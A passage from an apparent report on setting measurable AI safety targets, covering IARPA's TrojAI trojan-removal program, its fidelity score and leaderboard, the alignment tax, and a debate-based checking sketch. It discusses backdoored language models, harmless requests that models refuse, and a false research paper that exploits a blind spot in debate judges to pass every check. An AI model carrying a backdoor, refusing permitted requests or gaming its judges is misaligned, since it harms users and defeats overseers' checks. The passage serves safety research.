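| Anthropic's roadmap | None found | Separate goals; no numerical division found | None found | None found |
| TrojAI | None found for the whole program | Cross-entropy below 0.3465 in Round 1 | 0.693 for always answering 50% | None found |

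TrojAI is the only AI program in the table with both a numerical target and a baseline. Its testers planted the trojans themselves, so they always knew the correct answer, an advantage that most AI safety research lacks. IARPA's *TrojAI* lists four main research contractors and four testing partners but gives no budget.

The search found no comparable plan from OpenAI, although Buhl and colleagues list the company among those that have committed to documents similar to safety cases. A developer could use such documents to divide its work among, for example, alignment training, containment and monitoring, but it would still have to decide how much protection each should provide and how to measure it.

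### The alignment tax

The alignment tax is the extra cost or lost performance of a safer AI system compared with a less safe one. It is the closest thing in AI safety to a price per watt, because developers can measure it today and compare it between methods. Companies are also more likely to adopt a safer system if its alignment tax is low, just as they are more likely to adopt solar power if its price is low.

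Researchers usually measure lost performance by giving a model the same tests before and after safety training. OpenAI did this in 2022 with InstructGPT, a set of models trained to follow instructions. The models' scores fell on some standard language tests, but mixing ordinary text prediction back into the training recovered much of the loss. The alignment tax also includes extra computing, slower answers and harmless requests that a model refuses.

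TrojAI measured a similar tax when it asked teams to remove trojans. Its main score, fidelity, multiplies the share of the attack that a method removes by the share of the model's accuracy that remains:

fidelity = (fall in attack success ÷ original attack success) × (accuracy after ÷ accuracy before)

For language models, accuracy meant the score on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge with four options per question. These three entries come from a late 2024 leaderboard in the final report.

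| Entry | Attacks that still succeeded | MMLU score | Fidelity |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Highest fidelity | 66.3% | 57.8% | 0.52 |
| Highest MMLU score | 76.1% | 59.1% | 0.45 |
| Fewest successful attacks | 40.5% | 25.1% | 0.30 |

(The fidelity scores are higher than the formula gives for these averages, perhaps because NIST averaged over different groups of models.)

The entry with the highest MMLU score probably had the lowest tax, but about three-quarters of attacks still worked against it. The entry that stopped the most attacks left its models scoring no better than random guessing on MMLU. Even with the winner by fidelity, about two-thirds of attacks still worked.

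Combining safety and performance in one score can hide a serious danger, because high performance can make up for poor safety. A method that removes 80 percent of an attack and keeps all of a model's accuracy has a fidelity of 0.8, the same as a method that removes the whole attack and keeps 80 percent of the accuracy. If a single successful attack could cause a disaster, only the second method is acceptable.

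A low tax can't show that a system is safe, because the tax measures only the burden that safeguards add, and a system with no safeguards has no tax. By contrast, a solar price of one dollar per watt was itself most of what DOE wanted to achieve.

The tax could still serve as a target alongside a safety requirement. Costs such as extra computing add up roughly as solar costs do, so a developer could divide a cost target among safeguards. For example, it could allow them to raise running costs by 10 percent, with 4 percentage points for filters and 6 for monitoring. If the filters turned out cheaper, it could spend more on monitoring. The developer would have to set the required level of protection separately and test all the safeguards together.

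The debate sketch shows why the second number is necessary. The company would use the agent's research paper only if it passed every one of several debates. If a sound paper had a 99 percent chance of passing each debate, requiring ten passes would reject about 10 percent of sound papers. The company could measure this loss, which is part of the tax. If a false paper had an independent 50 percent chance of passing each debate, only about one in 1,000 would pass all ten. But a false paper that exploited a consistent blind spot in the judges could pass every time without changing the tax.
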